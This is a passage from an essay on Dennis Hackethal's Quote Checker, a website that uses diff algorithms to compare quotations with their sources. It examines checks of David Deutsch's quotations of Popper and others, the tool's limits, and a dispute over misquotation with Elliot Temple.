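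Hoeppner admits that the requirements are not yet detailed enough to turn into code. She also takes the ability to detect direct contradictions for granted, whereas Hackethal is trying to explain how a mind's critical abilities could arise from something simpler. His theory is more ambitious, but hers explains how criticism works in much more detail.

There is no known program or experiment based on Hackethal's theory. Hoeppner's critique mentions neither, and a brief search for code by Hackethal found nothing, though that is weak evidence that none exists. Programmers could easily test the claim about counters by running both versions with the same 13 places and the same error rate, then comparing the variants that appear. To test whether criticism can emerge, they would have to fill a memory with replicating ideas, leave out any built-in rule about contradictions, and see whether the ideas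 ever began to search for contradictions.

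## Checking quotations with software

Hackethal also uses software to look for errors in how people quote one another. In 2024 and 2025 he published a series of checks on Quote Checker, a website that compares a quotation with its source and marks the differences. Several of the checks are about Deutsch.

It is unclear who built the site. Neither the home page nor Quote Checker's *What's the big deal?*, an unsigned essay in favour of exact quotation, names a builder. The essay's writer borrows an argument from Deutsch, and one of the examples is a short proof that animals aren't sentient because they aren't creative, which is close to Hackethal's own view. These similarities suggest that Hackethal may have built the site, but his name on individual checks shows only that he uses it.

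The site covers much more than Deutsch. Of 25 checks listed on the home page, 20 concern Matthew Walker's 2017 book on sleep and its critic Alexey Guzey. Three of those 20 conclude that Guzey quoted a source properly, or mostly so. The other five include checks of quotations from Ayn Rand and from a manual for web developers. The list doesn't name the people who made these checks.

### How the comparison works

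A user enters the original text, the quotation and its style of ellipsis. The tool splits both texts into parts with a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text. Hackethal's checks use a single dot, which matches any one character, so the parts are individual letters, spaces and punctuation marks.

The tool usually compares the parts using an algorithm by the computer scientist Eugene Myers. *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) gives a fast way to find the fewest deletions and insertions that turn one sequence into another. This is equivalent to finding the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

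Myers treats the problem as a search for a path across a grid, with the original along the top and the quotation down the side. A step to the right deletes a character of the original, and a step down inserts a character of the quotation. Where the two characters match, a diagonal step keeps the character and doesn't count as an edit. The shortest edit script is the path from the top left to the bottom right with the fewest non-diagonal steps.

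The site's essay gives the example of a remark by the cryptocurrency investor Cameron Winklevoss about societies that have "perpetrated" terrible crimes. The Atlas Society, an organisation that promotes Rand's philosophy, quoted him as saying "perpetuated". Each word has 11 letters, and 10 of them match in order, so the shortest script deletes an "r" and inserts a "u". In general, if the two texts have N characters in total and the longest series of characters they share in order has length L, the shortest script has D = N − 2L steps, which here is 22 − 20 = 2.

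The time Myers's algorithm needs grows at most in proportion to N times D, where N is the combined length of the two texts and D is the smallest number of single-character deletions and insertions that turns one into the other. For two passages of 1,000 characters that differ by one replaced letter, N times D is 4,000, while the full grid has a million squares. The advantage shrinks when a quotation leaves out a long stretch of the original, because every missing character adds to D.

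The algorithm only finds the differences, and a separate set of rules determines which count as errors. Quoters must replace removed text with an ellipsis or a bracketed substitute, and put square brackets around anything they add. The tool shows removed text in red and added text in green, with a wavy red line under changes that break the rules.

The site's notes give the sentence "Tim had dinner, and he enjoyed it." Suppose someone shortens it to "Tim had dinner [...]." The shortest script deletes 18 characters, the comma and the 17 characters of "and he enjoyed it", and inserts the 5 characters of the ellipsis. The ellipsis covers the 17 characters it replaced, but a space separates it from the deleted comma, so the tool counts the comma as an unmarked deletion. If the quoter keeps the comma and writes "Tim had dinner, [...]." the tool finds nothing wrong.

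Many editors would prefer the version that fails the check. According to the notes, style guides differ on punctuation before an ellipsis, and users have to decide for themselves whether dropping it is acceptable. The notes also include a warning that the tool cannot judge meaning and that a clean result does not guarantee a proper quotation.

A check that Hackethal ran in June 2024, which found no errors, illustrates the last two limits. The quotation comes from a passage in which Deutsch answers Searle about brains and computers, and it replaces a long opening with "[John Searle argues]". That is a fair summary, but "[John Searle denies]" would also satisfy the rules, since they require only that the quoter put new words in brackets. Popper's asymmetry applies here too, because a comparison can refute the claim that a quotation is exact but can't prove that the quotation is fair.

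A mismatch shows a misquotation only if the user has entered the right original, since an exact copy of one edition could differ from another. Seven of the checks on Quote Checker's home page compare two electronic versions of Walker's book. The text listed for one of them puts the share of depressed patients who feel better after a night without sleep at 45 percent, while Guzey's quotation of Walker has 30 to 40 percent.

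### What the checks of Deutsch found

On 23 January 2024 Hackethal published *David Deutsch misquotes Karl Popper's The Myth of the Framework 2*. In the misquoted passage, Popper argues that organisms and scientists learn by producing something new themselves and then eliminating the errors, and that the environment never instructs them. The tool found nine issues in Deutsch's version.

Most of the nine differences are trivial. Four are lost italics and one is a missing footnote number. Two more come from a change of word order. Popper wrote that the Darwinian approach "allows only" instruction from within, and Deutsch quotes this as "only allows". Popper's order is slightly more precise, but readers would understand the sentence the same way.

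The tool also flagged Deutsch for dropping the words "In fact" at the start of a sentence, although he put an ellipsis there, directly after the previous sentence. As in the dinner example, the tool apparently matched the ellipsis to the full stop it replaced, found a space that both texts share, and then treated "In fact" as a separate, unmarked deletion. This looks like a false alarm, since most readers would take the ellipsis to cover the missing words.

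The remaining issue is serious. Deutsch cut one of Popper's sentences short and continued with a sentence from about 500 words later, in the next section of the essay, without marking the gap. In the missing part, Popper speculates about possible limits to Darwinism and warns against holding to it too dogmatically. He then says that he does conjecture that Darwinism is right, even for scientific discovery. The sentences Deutsch kept therefore represent Popper's position, but they make him seem more confident than he was, and readers would have no reason to look for the qualifications.

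Quote Checker's *David Deutsch misquotes Karl Popper's The Myth of the Framework* concerns a different passage, on the duty to remain optimistic. The only differences are a comma moved inside a quotation mark, as American publishers prefer, and a lost line break, neither of which changes the meaning. Both checks have titles that allege misquotation, but only the other check found a difference that could mislead a reader.

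The number of issues is also a poor guide. In February 2024, in *David Deutsch misquotes Nick Squires's Telegraph article*, Hackethal checked a passage that Deutsch had quoted on his blog. The newspaper article was about Italian researchers who had concluded that only ultraviolet lasers could have produced the markings on the Turin Shroud. The tool reported 18 issues, twice as many as for the longer passage from Popper.

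Twelve of the 18 issues have a single cause. Deutsch had linked the opening words, "They concluded", to the article, so the comparison included the link's address. Some letters of the address happen to occur in the same order in "They concluded". The tool, which this time used the Histogram algorithm instead of Myers's, treated those letters as unchanged and split the rest into 12 separate issues. Four more issues come from straight quotation marks that had become curly.

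The remaining two both come from one omission. Deutsch ran together two sentences that are several paragraphs apart in the article. To avoid copying too much of the article, Hackethal replaced those paragraphs with an ellipsis in his copy of the original text, and the tool flagged the ellipsis as missing from Deutsch's version. Both sentences keep their wording and meaning, so the quotation would mislead a reader only into thinking that one directly follows the other.

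Hackethal's notes on this check are more useful than the count. He writes that a link should be separate from the quotation, and that Deutsch's use of italics for long quotations isn't ideal. He considers the curly quotation marks no "big deal" and thinks Deutsch's blogging software probably produced them.

He also checks people who quote Deutsch. In April 2024 Hackethal faulted "Deutsch Explains" for leaving out the word "Moreover" before Deutsch's claim that there is only one way of making progress. Quote Checker's *Eric Schmidt misquotes David Deutsch, omits Popper attribution* describes a more consequential case. Deutsch had alluded in a tweet to a line of Popper's, and Schmidt's careless quotation lost the allusion. Someone noticed how similar the words were to Popper's, and Deutsch felt he had to reply that he had credited Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity*.

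Other readers had found mistakes in that book. *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions*, an enthusiastic summary of Deutsch's ideas on the online forum LessWrong, reports "a few minor misquotes of Popper, Turing and others" in an update but still calls the book excellent. This finding doesn't rest on Hackethal's checks, but it may not be wholly independent, because a commenter had linked to a critique by a former colleague of Deutsch's who had also written about the misquotations.

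### Whether small changes matter

Quote Checker's essay starts with what quotation marks mean. In a 1992 law journal article, *The Right to Misquote*, Marta Stanton argued that readers lower their guard when they see quotation marks because they expect the exact words. The essay agrees, and calls it "a type of fraud" to signal exactness without delivering it. Stanton would still accept some minor alterations, as well as a misquotation if the person quoted chose to be associated with it. The essay rejects both exceptions.

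"Fraud" is too strong a word for a slip, since it normally implies an intention to deceive. The writer has a better argument, taken from Deutsch, that no text has an obvious meaning and every reader has to recreate the meaning by guessing. So a quoter can't be sure that a change is harmless, and sometimes even the original author can't. But that isn't a reason to treat all changes alike. Hackethal had to judge whether a difference mattered when he dismissed the curly quotation marks, and he was surely right to dismiss them.

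The writer also argues that errors compound when people copy from one another. Deutsch's 1985 paper on quantum computing provides a good example from outside the site. It has "function which would naturally be regarded as computable" in quotation marks, but Alan Turing, in the 1936 paper that founded the theory of computation, wrote "numbers which could naturally be regarded as computable". A reader signing as Dec pointed out the difference in the comments on *Checking Szasz quotes* (2021), a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations in which Alan Forrester compares quotations with their sources by hand.

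The change from "numbers" to "function" does little harm by itself, because Turing remarked in the same paper that computable functions are almost as easy to define. But Dec also found lecture slides from a Stanford course that credited Turing with Deutsch's whole sentence, including the part about "the universal Turing machine", which made Turing appear to have named the machine after himself. Somebody who copied from Deutsch could not tell which words were Turing's, which is the kind of damage the essay's writer has in mind.

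### The dispute with Elliot Temple

Elliot Temple, who writes about philosophy on a site called Critical Fallibilism, was checking Deutsch's quotations well before Hackethal's 2024 checks. When Dec found the altered Turing phrase, Temple published a post about it. Temple also noticed that Deutsch had given the wrong volume number for Turing's paper, 442 instead of 42, and reported the error in the comments at Conjectures and Refutations.

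Temple's standard is about as strict as the one on Hackethal's site. In *Misquoting and scholarship norms*, written for the Effective Altruism Forum before December 2022, Temple imagines finding one wrong word in a quotation in a book the forum's members like. He doubts that they would care, even though the error would be a reason to check the other quotations and find out what had gone wrong. In *Misquoting is conceptually similar to deadnaming*, he adds that misquotations are more common because people disagree about whether complaining about them is pedantic.

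On 6 February 2025 Hackethal accused Temple of the same fault. One of his checks concerns the acknowledgments of *A Window on Intelligence*. Temple quoted the words about Deutsch but omitted the beginning of the sentence, where Hackethal thanks three other people, and did not mark the omission with an ellipsis. Quote Checker's *Elliot Temple misquotes A Window on Intelligence 3* covers the sentence on Bostrom. Temple correctly put "[Bostrom's]" in brackets but stopped before the end of the sentence, again without an ellipsis.

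Neither omission changes what Hackethal said about Deutsch or Bostrom, and many publishers wouldn't call them errors. Under the *Chicago Manual of Style*, one of the two guides mentioned in the site's essay, a quotation normally needs no ellipsis before its first word or after its last.

The complaint in *Elliot Temple misquotes Dennis Hackethal* (2025) is stronger. The tool found only two issues, an opening word and a long ending that Temple had left out. But the ending qualifies the part he kept and leads to a different recommendation from the one a reader would expect from the quotation. Hackethal called the result "egregiously misleading", which is a reasonable reading of the wording alone. But his check doesn't include the text around Temple's quotation, so it can't rule out that Temple paraphrased the rest there.

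Only Hackethal's side of this dispute is known, since no reply from Temple has been found. Temple's posts on misquotation explain the standard he applies to others, but he wrote them more than two years before these checks.
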